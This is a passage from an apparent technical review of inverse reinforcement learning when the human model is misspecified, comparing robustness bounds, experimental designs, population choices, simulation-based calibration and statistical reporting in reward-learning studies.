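The "half" is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error cannot exceed a quarter of the maximum, though an error of that size is still large.

The proof changes the user's behaviour exactly at the observed actions. For example, suppose a user sets a dial between 0 and 1. The learner assumes that a user with θ = 1 chooses setting a with probability density 2a, which favours high settings, and that a user with θ = 0 chooses it with density 2(1 − a), which favours low ones. It sees one setting, 0.9, where the densities are 1.8 and 0.2, and infers that θ is 1.

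Now suppose the user with θ = 0 has a quirk, so that their density is 3 instead of 0.2 in a window 0.0001 wide around 0.9. Their most likely setting is now 0.9, and a learner that knew about the quirk would infer from a setting of 0.9 that θ is 0. Yet the divergence is only 0.0005, and a narrower window would make it smaller.

Hong and colleagues consider such users unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data fall. The user in the example lands in the window only three times in ten thousand, and settings just outside it remain rare. The construction also requires continuous actions. If the user had two buttons and the learner expected one to be pressed 12% of the time, raising that to 50% would take a divergence of 0.43.

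### When a small bias stays small

The positive theorem averages over the demonstrations a user could give, so unusual datasets matter less. It also needs two assumptions. One is identifiability, which means that a single θ* best explains the demonstrations under the user's true model. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, but they treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

The other condition is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some constant c above zero. Once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it therefore cannot become more likely again. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that this natural-sounding condition can fail, using a 3-by-3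 grid world where moving up from the centre is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Under these assumptions,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

With unlimited data, the estimate θ̃ minimizes the learner's surprise, which is the average of −ln π̃ over the user's actions. Log-concavity implies that the surprise at θ* is higher than at θ̃ by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The surprise at θ* also exceeds the minimum for any possible model by exactly the weighted divergence, so (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most that divergence. This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues require it of the true user as well.

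For example, suppose a user repeatedly chooses between button A, worth θ, and a button worth nothing. θ lies between 0 and 2, and its true value is 1. The user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.8, but the learner assumes β = 1. The user presses A 69% of the time, while the learner would expect 73% from someone with θ = 1, so the divergence is 0.0042. The smallest curvature on this range is c = 0.089. The bound on the squared error is therefore 0.093, which allows an error of about 0.3. With plenty of data, the learner infers θ = 0.8, an error of 0.2.

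If θ could range from 0 to 10, c would drop to 0.000045, because users with a θ near 10 almost always press A and their behaviour hardly changes with θ. The bound would then be about 180, but the squared error cannot exceed 100. The theorem is informative only when behaviour responds noticeably to the reward throughout the range.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two particular biases. For a user who is wrong about how the environment responds, the limit is

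2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between believed and true probabilities for any action. A similar formula covers a wrong discount factor. Both show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does. However, with five actions, rewards up to 3 and γ = 0.98, as in their grid worlds, the limit is 75,000 × Δ, which is too loose to predict anything.

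### Simulated biases in grid worlds and Lunar Lander

The experiments test whether the error stays small for biases that nobody designed to fool the learner. The first experiment used three 8-by-4 grid worlds with walls, lava, a distant goal worth θ = 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The user could move in four directions or stay put, and moves did not go as intended 30% of the time. The learner assumed a noisily optimal user and searched 64 values of θ between 1 and 4.

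Some simulated users underestimated the chance of slipping and headed past the lava for the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. Hong and colleagues varied the strength of each bias and computed the users' behaviour exactly, which eliminated sampling noise. For both biases, the reward error rose with the weighted divergence, but less than proportionally. In one grid world, the reward error grew especially fast as the user's belief about slipping became less accurate. The divergence grew fast there too, so it predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

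The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. θ was the pad's horizontal position, which differed across the three environments. The learner assumed a near-optimal pilot and searched 32 positions, separately for each of 10 datasets of 10,000 observations. One kind of simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft and came down short of the pad. Another was still learning the game, which the experimenters simulated by stopping the pilot's training early. The reward error again grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

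These tests cover different strengths of bias but very few rewards. All the grid worlds had the same true θ, and each lander environment had one pad. Hong and colleagues take the results as a sign that natural biases satisfy log-concavity, but they do not report a value of c for any experiment. Their learning pilot also follows a fixed policy throughout the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier work on human error for assuming a fixed policy, since real learners change as they go.

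### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 10 people, including members of their own laboratory, in a version of Lunar Lander with few actions. The experimenters knew the true reward because the players' task was to land on a pad whose position they knew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center.

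The experimenters pooled all the recordings and trained one policy to imitate them. This clone served as the true user. For the learner's model, they mixed the near-optimal pilot with the clone, choosing the clone's action with probability α. As α rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell, with no sign that a small model error could cause a very large reward error. They found the same pattern when they kept the learner's model near-optimal and mixed the demonstrator instead.

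Mixing in more of the true policy always reduces the divergence, and at α = 1 the model is exact, so part of this result was inevitable. The steady fall in reward error in between is the informative part. In practice, researchers don't have the true policy to mix in. They correct a human model one error at a time, which can make the estimate worse if the errors had been cancelling each other out.

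Pooling also removed the differences between players. If half of them overshot the pad and half fell short, the clone would sometimes overshoot and sometimes fall short, and a learner could do well on the clone while misjudging every individual. The experiment therefore tests the learner on a bias that nobody programmed, but only on one composite user.

### Why other proofs point the other way

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and set a stricter standard, counting the inferred reward as correct only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. By this standard, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational user tolerates a wrong β but no other error in its user model. If the inferred and true rewards only need to share their best policies, this learner also tolerates any user who takes every action sometimes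 and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal user tolerates no error by either standard.

A wrong β is harmless here because halving β changes behaviour in the same way as halving every reward. In the two-button case, Hong and colleagues count inferring 0.8 instead of 1 as an error, but Skalse and Abate do not, because button A is still the better one. A wrong β is only harmless when the learner has enough data. In the MAVRL tests, it was very damaging when the learner had a single, nearly random demonstration.

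None of the standard human models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the 2023 results as showing that a wrong human model almost always produces an incorrect reward, a summary that fits the stricter standard better than the weaker one. Skalse and Abate themselves expected a small error in the discount factor to leave the resulting policies similar.

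Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the human's, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can reach 0.5, where a distance of 1 means that the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. At a distance of 0.5, the standardised rewards have a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

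In a variant of their example, a user can go straight to the end for a reward of 1 or take a two-step detour worth nothing. The user's discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.9. The learner could infer that the detour gives a reward of −90 on the first step and 100 on the second. This explains the user's behaviour perfectly, because at the assumed discount factor the detour is worth 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0. But at the user's discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth 0.95 × 100 − 90 = 5, so it looks better than going straight. A learner that assumes 0.949 could make the same mistake by inferring rewards of −9,490 and 10,000, which make the detour worth 10 at the user's discount factor.

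Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a robot that tries to move right on a slippery floor is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. On a floor where the robot never slips, the second function penalises moving right, while the first still rewards it.

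They also prove that a small change in the observed behaviour can turn the inferred reward into nearly its opposite. This holds for every human model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann model. For example, a user with β = 1 chooses A over B 50.025% of the time if A is worth 0.001 more, and 49.975% of the time if A is worth 0.001 less. Excluding rewards that are small overall doesn't prevent this, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without affecting behaviour.

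### The assumptions that separate them

Skalse and Abate object to the earlier analysis on three grounds: squared distance is a poor measure of reward error, demonstrations rarely fit just one reward, and Hong and colleagues left log-concavity mostly unexamined. The table compares the assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues, positive theorem | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of reward error | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
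| Rewards the learner can infer | Parameters with one best fit | In the broadest case, any reward for every move |
| Human model | Strongly log-concave in the parameters | Any continuous model, or any that ignores shaping or redistribution |
| Type of guarantee | Average over datasets, for the true reward | Must hold for every possible reward |

The theorems don't contradict each other. In the detour example, many rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, so the log-probabilities are flat in some directions. This makes the constant c zero, so Hong and colleagues' bound sets no limit on the error in the reward. In the example with A and B, the results measure the same mistake in different units. The squared distance between 0.001 and −0.001 is 0.000004, but the STARC distance is 1. A robot that makes this mistake loses only 0.001 per choice, but that is the most it could lose.

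Hong and colleagues' grid-world learner could not have made the detour mistake because it searched for a single number, the value of the goal. A wrong discount factor could change that number but not add penalties or rewards along the way. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one move carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The restriction is safe only if the true reward satisfies it. They also point out that if a guarantee covers a set of likely rewards, it holds with the probability that the true reward is in that set, provided the learner chooses from the set whenever it can. The severity of misspecification therefore depends partly on how rewards are distributed among users.

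Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that only has to imitate a person doesn't need the person's true reward. Their warning is about using IRL to find out what people want.

### Bounds with weaker assumptions

Villin and colleagues answer some of these objections in their 2026 work on choosing mazes. Their learner ignores any direction of the reward that behaviour can't reveal, such as shaping, so the demonstrations don't have to fit only one reward. They also bound the regret instead of the parameter error. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for example by being noisier, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. However, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that the learner knows how each maze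 works.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) relaxes the assumption about the environment, though for learning from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The learner can't see the full state and has to estimate it using an imperfect model. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the estimation error, so reducing that error 100-fold reduces the bias about 10-fold. The proof again relies on a curvature condition similar to log-concavity.

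Both results show that small errors can have limited effects when the learner considers a restricted family of rewards and the data are informative about that family. Neither contradicts the 2024 theorems, which cover learners without such restrictions.

### A bias nobody chose

Two biases with the same divergence can have different effects on the inferred reward. Suppose the user in the two-button example also chooses, equally often, between two identical doors. One user presses the buttons with β = 0.8 and picks doors at random, so the learner's estimate of θ is off by 0.2. Another presses the buttons as the learner's model predicts but goes through the left door 54.6% of the time. Each user's behavior diverges from the model by 0.0042 on one choice and not at all on the other, but the second user's bias doesn't affect the learner's estimate because no value of θ would explain a preference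 for the left door.

A bias does most harm when it makes people act as if they had a different reward. The lander players' mistake probably had this effect, since a craft that lands short looks as if its pilot were aiming for a nearer pad. Testing a method on chosen biases can show whether it fails on any of them or makes only modest errors on all of them, but not how closely the behavior caused by an untested bias resembles the effect of a change in reward. A good result for short-sighted users is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for people who misjudge gravity.

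Hong and colleagues' bound covers unknown biases where its assumptions hold, but to use it a designer needs the curvature of the assumed model and the divergence between that model and people's actual behavior. The designer can calculate the curvature without observing anyone. To measure the divergence, the designer has to observe people pursuing an assigned reward, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, so the resulting bound may not hold when people pursue their own goals.

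## Choosing the population and the average

The users' rewards partly determine how much harm a wrong human model does, as well as every average score in these experiments. The experimenters chose their users in very different ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew hundreds of weight vectors from a wide range. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, chose a single true weight vector for each of three simulated tasks and ran each version of their method eight times on each.

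| Experiment | True rewards | Number tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 3 or 10 weights, each uniform between −1 and 1 | 500 vectors in each condition |
| Wilde and Alonso-Mora | 3, 4 or 8 weights, each uniform between 0 and 1 | 100 vectors for each of 40 seeds |
| Chan and colleagues | 3 weights with 4 possible values each | 64 vectors in 20 random environments |
| Losey and O'Malley | 4, 8 or 16 random weights, plus a teaching strategy uniform between −1 and 1 | 900 users |
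| Ghosal and colleagues | 4 weights forming a vector of length 1 | 10 vectors, with 2 seeds |
| Palan and colleagues | 3 or 4 weights, chosen by the experimenters | 1 vector per task |

A uniform distribution over weights isn't neutral, because the preferences it gives users depend on the units of the features. Suppose users dislike both path length and collision risk, and each weight is uniform between 0 and 1. If the robot measures length in metres, half of the users would accept a one-metre detour to avoid one unit of risk. If it measures length in centimetres, the same detour counts as 100 units of length, and only one user in 200 would accept it.

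Uniform weights also make some kinds of people extremely rare, such as those who care about a single feature. With ten weights between −1 and 1, only about one user in a hundred million has nine weights within 0.1 of zero. A test on this population therefore provides almost no evidence about such people.

### How the range sets the scale

The range of the weights determines what score a learner would get by chance. Take two weight vectors drawn independently, with n weights each. If the weights are uniform between 0 and 1, the average product of two of them is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3. With many weights, the cosine alignment is therefore close to

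(n/4) / (n/3) = 0.75

If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the average square is still 1/3, but positive and negative products cancel out, so the average alignment between random guesses and true weights is 0. An alignment of 0.75 is therefore well above chance in this population, but only chance level in the population with positive weights. With few features, the chance level for positive weights is slightly higher, about 0.80 for three features and 0.76 for eight.

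A learner can do better than a random guess without seeing any demonstrations by assuming that every user gives all features equal weight. Its average alignment with users whose weights are drawn between 0 and 1 is then about 0.87, so a score of 0.90 is only about a quarter of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The high chance level may also have weakened the correlations that Wilde and Alonso-Mora found between alignment and reward. Their random estimates had only positive weights, so few had a low alignment, and a correlation tends to be weaker when one of its variables has a narrow range.

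Log loss has a similar problem. The 64 reward vectors used by Chan and colleagues give a starting log loss of 4.16. If each weight could take eight values instead of four, there would be 512 vectors and the starting loss would be 6.24. Evidence strong enough to single out one of the original vectors might then leave eight candidates, giving a loss of 2.08 instead of 0.

Ghosal and colleagues build the chance level into their measure of regret:

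normalised regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

Each R is the true reward earned by one of three policies: the best one for the inferred reward, a random one, and the best one for the true reward. A perfect learner scores 0, and one that only matches the random policy scores 1. Normalising makes different tasks easier to compare, but it can exaggerate small losses. If the best policy earns 10, the random policy earns 9.9 and the learner's policy earns 9.8, the normalised regret is 2, although the user has lost only 2% of the available reward.

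### Which users have regret in the paperclip task

The office-supplies task from the 2016 paper shows how much a result can depend on the population. In the original version, θ can be any number between 0 and 1, and the user can also make one of each item. The robot again makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the user values these options at 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50 respectively.

An expert user makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. Making one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is, so an expert does that only when θ is exactly 1/2. After seeing two paperclips, a robot with a uniform prior over θ can infer only that θ is between 1/2 and 1. Its mean estimate of θ is then 0.75, so it expects 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5 and makes them.

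This is a mistake only if 90θ is less than 50, which means that θ is below 5/9. Similarly, making 90 staples is a mistake only if θ is above 4/9. All the regret therefore falls on users between 4/9 and 5/9, who are nearly indifferent between the two items and would prefer the larger mixed batch. Their regret falls in a straight line from 5 in the middle of this band to 0 at its edges, so it averages 2.5. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, one user in nine is in the band:

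average regret = (1/9) × 2.5 + (8/9) × 0 = 0.28

An instructive user also considers what the robot will do next. Making two paperclips earns 2θ now and 90θ later, or 92θ in total, while making one of each earns 1 + 50 = 51. An instructive user with θ between 1/2 and 51/92 therefore makes one of each. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92, which gives the interval that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. The upper limit is about 0.554, just below 5/9, or 0.556. One user in 414 falls in this gap or the matching one at the lower end, where regret is at most 0.11. The average regret across all users is 0.00013. Teaching also reduces users' reward during the demonstration, but only by 0.006 on average.

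Now suppose that every user is in the band, with θ uniform between 4/9 and 5/9, while the robot keeps its uniform prior over the whole range. The robot behaves as before, but the average regret after expert demonstrations is 2.5, nine times as high. If no users are in the band, the average is 0. In general, if a share p of users is in the band and θ is uniform there, the average is 2.5p.

The regret of 2.5 is entirely due to the robot's prior. A robot that knew all users were in the band would conclude from two paperclips that θ is between 1/2 and 5/9, with a mean of 0.528. It would expect 90 paperclips to be worth 47.5, so it would make 50 of each instead and have no regret.

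### What a well-specified test can check

When θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the users really are experts, as the robot assumes, the paperclip test is well-specified. In a test like this, no other learner can have a lower average loss than a Bayesian learner that computes its posterior exactly and picks the best response. The reason is clear if the average is taken over demonstrations first:

average loss = E_ξ [ E_θ|ξ [ L(θ, θ̂(ξ)) ] ]

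The inner expectation is over the users who might have given demonstration ξ. For every demonstration, a Bayesian learner picks the response (a policy, if the loss is regret) that minimises this expectation, so no other learner can have a lower total expected loss. Apart from sampling noise and errors in computation, the experimenter determines the outcome by choosing the population.

Changing the population can reverse the ranking. A cautious robot that ignores the demonstration and always makes 50 of each has an average regret of 17.8 in the well-specified test, against 0.28 for the Bayesian robot. If all users are in the band between 4/9 and 5/9, the cautious robot has no regret and the Bayesian robot has 2.5. The well-specified test can't reveal this because it draws its users from the Bayesian robot's prior, which is wrong for this second population. It tests how well the robot computes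 the consequences of its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe real users.

Several of the experiments are partly open to this objection. In Losey and O'Malley's screw-sorting task, the joint learner had the right list of teaching strategies and, when the strategies were equally common, the right starting probabilities, so its lead over robots that assumed a single strategy was expected. The version with the wrong starting probabilities was more informative because the joint learner could have lost. The 2016 grid experiment drew its reward weights from the robot's prior, so the robot was right about how the weights were distributed, but neither the expert nor the instructive user behaved as it assumed.

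Chan and colleagues deliberately ran a well-specified test by giving the learner the correct model of each user. They wanted to know how much each kind of user reveals, and an exact learner with the right assumptions measures that best. The 0.28 in the paperclip task also comes from a well-specified test. No robot could do better with expert demonstrations from that population, so the figure measures what the demonstrations don't reveal.

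Testing the learner on simulated users who satisfy its assumptions also helps diagnose poor performance. The posterior can be computed exactly only for small problems, so in larger ones the learner has to approximate it. If the learner does badly even when all its assumptions are true, the cause must be the approximation, the code or uninformative demonstrations. These causes are much harder to separate from the effects of misspecification if an experimenter starts with simulated users who violate the assumptions.

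### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians have a formal version of this check, called simulation-based calibration. Talts and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, present it as a general way to validate any Bayesian algorithm that produces posterior samples. It improves on a method that Cook, Gelman and Rubin published in 2006. The chapter *Simulation-Based Calibration* in the manual for Stan, a widely used statistics program, explains that the check relies on Bayesian inference being calibrated by construction when the data come from the model.

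For a reward learner, the experimenter draws θ from the prior, simulates a demonstration from the assumed human model, and has the learner draw, say, three samples from its posterior. The experimenter then counts how many samples are below the true θ. If the computation is correct, the true value and the three samples are all draws from the same posterior, so every ordering of the four is equally likely. Over many repetitions, counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 should each occur 25% of the time.

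Suppose a bug makes the paperclip robot overconfident. After two paperclips, it draws its samples from between 0.6 and 1 instead of between 0.5 and 1, and it makes the mirror-image mistake after two staples. A fifth of the users who make paperclips have a θ below 0.6, so all three of the robot's samples are above the true value. Over all users, the four counts occur 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the time. An excess of counts at the two ends is the usual sign of a posterior that is too narrow.

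With this bug, the robot would still make 90 paperclips after seeing two, so a test that measured only regret would miss it. However, a learner that ignores every demonstration and samples from its prior would pass the calibration check. It would produce all four counts equally often, because the true θ is also a draw from the prior. To catch this, the experimenter can rank a quantity that depends on the demonstration, such as the demonstration's probability under each value of θ. The true value should tend to give the demonstration a higher probability than random draws from the prior do. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity affects what the check can detect.

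*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for any single parameter value. For example, after two paperclips, the correct robot's central 80% interval for θ runs from 0.55 to 0.95. This interval contains the true value for 80% of the users who make paperclips, but it always does for a user with θ = 0.7 and never does for a user with θ = 0.52, who is one of the users with regret.

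*Bayesian Workflow* describes a spectrum from calibration over the whole prior to comparison with a single true value. The tests by Palan and colleagues are close to the single-value end. Testing a single value takes less computation, since calibration requires running the learner many times, but a good or bad result may be peculiar to that value.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent variant that checks whether the inference works conditional on the data already observed, instead of across everything the prior allows. For a robot that has watched one person, this would test the computation on rewards that could plausibly be that person's. But the robot's prior and its model of the user still determine which rewards count as plausible, so the variant would not reveal an error in either.

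### Mean, median and worst case

The mean regret in the paperclip task is 0.28, but most users have none. The table shows other summaries of the same regrets. A 95th percentile of 2.75 means that 95% of users have a regret of 2.75 or less.

| Regret | Expert, θ uniform from 0 to 1 | Expert, θ uniform from 4/9 to 5/9 | Instructive, θ uniform from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.0001 |
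| Median | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 | 0.11 |

For expert users, the worst case is the same in both populations. It depends only on which users are possible, whereas the mean and the percentiles also depend on how common they are. This makes the worst case attractive when nobody knows the real proportions. But it is hard to estimate from a sample, which may not include the worst user. It can also be extreme. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that it has no limit if features can differ without limit. An upper percentile of regret, or equivalently a low percentile of reward, is a compromise that the experimenter can estimate from a few hundred users.

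A large gap between the mean and the median suggests that a minority of cases differ from the rest. In the drinks-serving task, Wilde and Alonso-Mora found a mean correlation of 0.80 between training and test reward, but a median of 0.91. Training reward was a very good guide to test reward in most combinations of user and scene, but a few much weaker correlations pulled the mean down. In the path-planning task, the mean was 0.44 and the median was 0.47, so the relationship was usually weak.

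The mean also adds up rewards that may not be comparable between users. If two users want the same things but one has weights twice as large, that user adds twice as much regret to the average for the same robot behaviour. With three weights between −1 and 1, the length of the weight vector can range from 0 to 1.73. Ghosal and colleagues avoid these differences by giving every weight vector a length of 1, but that is also a value judgement, since it assumes that everyone cares equally strongly about the task.

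### Results for subgroups and other populations

An average can also hide which users a method suits. Suppose method A gives everyone a regret of 1, while method B gives 90% of users a regret of 0 and the other 10% a regret of 8. B has the lower mean, 0.8, and the lower median. But if more than 12.5% of real users belong to the group that B serves badly, A has the lower mean. Reporting results for each group lets readers calculate the mean for the mix of users they have in mind.

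The useful groups may not be obvious beforehand. In the paperclip task, dividing users into those who prefer paperclips and those who prefer staples would give both groups an average of 0.28. Dividing them by how strongly they prefer one item would reveal the problem. A scene's difficulty can also depend on the user. In two of the driving scenes plotted by Wilde and Alonso-Mora, almost any estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users but not for the fifth. Averaging over users in those scenes would hide the fifth user's worse results.

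If the experimenter records each user's θ and loss, readers can also estimate the average for another population without running the test again. They weight each user by how much more or less common such users are in the new population:

new average = (1/N) Σᵢ w(θᵢ) Lᵢ, where w(θ) = p_new(θ) / p_simulated(θ)

Reweighting the uniform population to represent one where everyone is between 4/9 and 5/9 gives users in this band a weight of 9 and all others a weight of 0. Only about 56 of 500 simulated users would count. The estimate of 2.5 would have a standard error of about 0.37, compared with 0.06 if all 500 had come from the new population.

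Reweighting cannot add users who were missing from the original population. No weighting of the paperclip users can represent someone for whom the fiftieth paperclip is worth less than the first, because under any one θ every paperclip is worth the same amount. Reweighting also assumes that the learner stays the same. If the learner was trained on the simulated users, as Schwarzer and colleagues' network was, the experimenter has to retrain it on the new population.

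Some conclusions hold for any weighting of the population. In the paperclip task, the robot's regret after an instructive demonstration is never higher than after an expert one, for any θ. The instructive user's average advantage can therefore fall to zero if nobody's θ is near the middle, but it can't become negative. To check whether this also holds in the 500-reward grid experiment, we would need the difference for each reward, because the two means don't show whether the expert did better for some of them.

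### What counts as one observation

The size of a sample depends on what the experimenter counts, as the F statistics in two of the experiments show. An F statistic comes with two numbers. The first is the number of groups compared, minus one. The second is roughly the number of observations, minus the number of averages the analysis estimates.

Losey and O'Malley report F(2, 891) = 23.8 for the effect of the number of features on how well their robot inferred a user's strategy. The first degrees-of-freedom value is 2 because they compared three numbers of features. The second is 891 because they simulated 100 users in each of nine conditions, and 900 − 9 = 891. Treating the 900 users as independent observations is reasonable because each had a separately generated grid, reward and strategy.

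Chan and colleagues report F(8, 806372) = 6102.93 for the effect of the type of user on log loss. They compared a rational user with eight others, which gives the 8. The second number matches a count of individual demonstrations. There were 20 environments, 64 reward vectors, 7 starting states, 10 repetitions and 9 types of user:

20 × 64 × 7 × 10 × 9 = 806,400

Subtracting 1 for the overall average, 8 for the types of user and 19 for the environments leaves 806,372.

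The 806,400 demonstrations came from only 20 environments, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about random environments. The analysis did allow for some environments being harder than others for every type of user. But a bias might be very informative in one environment and useless in the next, and we can't learn how often that happens in new environments by collecting more demonstrations from the same 20. For a claim about new environments, the natural observation is the average for one type of user in one environment, which would make the second number (9 − 1) × (20 − 1) = 152. Chan and colleagues did treat environments as the unit when they calculated the error bars in the same paper, by repeatedly resampling the 20 environments.

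The F values can also be converted into effect sizes. Among the variation that remains after setting aside the other factors, the share that an effect explains is

F × d₁ / (F × d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two numbers in brackets. This is 5.1% for Losey and O'Malley's result and 5.7% for Chan and colleagues'. One F is about 256 times the other, but the two effects account for similar shares of the variation.

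The analysis of variance also used the best setting of each bias, chosen on the same 20 environments. A bias with many settings had many chances to do well, while the rational user had only one. Choosing the settings in one group of environments and comparing them in another would remove this advantage.

Smaller studies face the same question of what to count. Ghosal and colleagues averaged their simulations over 10 random rewards with 2 seeds each, which gives 20 runs but only 10 rewards. Their error bars for real people come from 35 trials by 7 people. If ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same person, the trials are worth about

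35 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, that is about 12, and the error bars should be about 1.7 times as wide. Palan and colleagues' eight runs, like the ten in the MAVRL tests, all use the same true reward, so they can't show how much the results vary between users.

When the number of runs is limited, simulating more users is usually better than running each user more often. Suppose the variance of the loss is 1 between users and 1 between runs for the same user. With 20 runs, the variance of the average loss is 0.1 for 20 users tested once, 0.15 for 10 users tested twice, and 1.05 for a single user tested 20 times.

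### What more simulated users can't fix

A test with few users can miss an important group. If one user in nine has regret, as in the paperclip task, a sample of ten users has a 31% chance of including no such user. The experimenter would then report an average regret of 0, with an error bar of 0. With 500 users, that chance is negligible.

More users also make the estimated average more precise. Regret in the uniform paperclip population has a standard deviation of 0.92, so the standard error is 0.04 with 500 users and 0.004 with 50,000. But both samples estimate the same average, 0.28. If real users were all nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples, their average regret would be 2.5, and the larger sample's estimate would be no closer to that than the smaller one's.

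The error in predicting how a learner will do with real users has two parts:

estimate − real average = (estimate − simulated average) + (simulated average − real average)

The error in estimating real people's average result from simulated users has two parts. The first comes from testing a limited number of simulated users. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, and the error bar measures only this part. The second is the difference between the average for the whole simulated population and the average for real people. It depends on how the two populations differ in their rewards and in how they demonstrate them, and reducing it requires data about people. Without such data, running the test on several quite different simulated populations at least shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of population.

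## Experiments that used both simulated users and people

To check whether a result from simulated users holds for people, an experimenter has to run the same comparison on people and find a substitute for their unknown reward parameters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the researchers who proposed them.

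### Substitutes for the true reward

When people's own rewards are unknown, researchers usually assign them one, as Hong and colleagues did with their landing task. This allows the same calculations as in a simulation but doesn't test whether a method can learn people's own goals.

Participants also have to understand the goal they are assigned. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people to judge short clips of a delivery van. They removed anyone who did badly on comprehension questions or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, since hitting a sheep cost $50 and choosing that clip probably reflected confusion or inattention. If people were pursuing their own goals, an experimenter couldn't tell confusion from an unusual preference.

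Another substitute is to ask people how well the robot did. In *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), 12 people supervised a fleet of simulated robots with and without automatic help. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they had guided the robots successfully, and the average was 2.25 without help and 3.92 with it. After they saw their scores, the averages were 2.92 and 3.25, and the difference was no longer significant, even though the help had significantly improved the scores. Ratings therefore depend on what people know about the outcome. They also don't show how the robot would behave in situations that nobody has rated.

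Experimenters can also test how well a learner predicts choices it hasn't seen before, but it can predict every one and still infer the wrong goal. For example, suppose a learner assumes that people prefer whichever of two equally long clips earns more reward. It would predict the same choices with a penalty of 1 for every step in a maze as with a bonus of 1, because switching from one to the other adds the same amount to both clips. But a robot with the penalty would hurry to the exit, while a robot with the bonus would never leave.

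### Measuring a person's rationality

Ghosal and colleagues asked whether a learner should measure how reliable a person is or assume a rationality coefficient of β = 1, as much earlier work does. Their users moved around a 10-by-10 grid with four tile colours and a goal in one corner. The learner received demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or stop signals, which show when the user would halt the robot.

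In the calibration phase, each user gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards. The learner then set β to the value that made this feedback most probable. For example, if a person answers 20 comparisons in which one option is worth 1 more than the other, and picks the better one 16 times, the best fit is β = ln(16/4), or about 1.4. If they pick it only 12 times, the best fit is about 0.4. With simulated Boltzmann-rational users, the average error in β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three kinds of feedback.

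The learner then inferred a new reward from five more pieces of feedback. When users were very noisy, the learner with the fitted β had much lower average regret over the 10 random rewards than the one that used β = 1, and did about as well as one given the true value. When users were more reliable than β = 1 implies, using β = 1 barely affected regret but increased the parameter error.

Overestimating β does more harm because the learner then treats mistakes as strong evidence about the reward. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the best one. The probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^−β, which is 0.37 for an assumed β of 1 but 0.00005 for an assumed β of 10, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward when the assumed β is too high.

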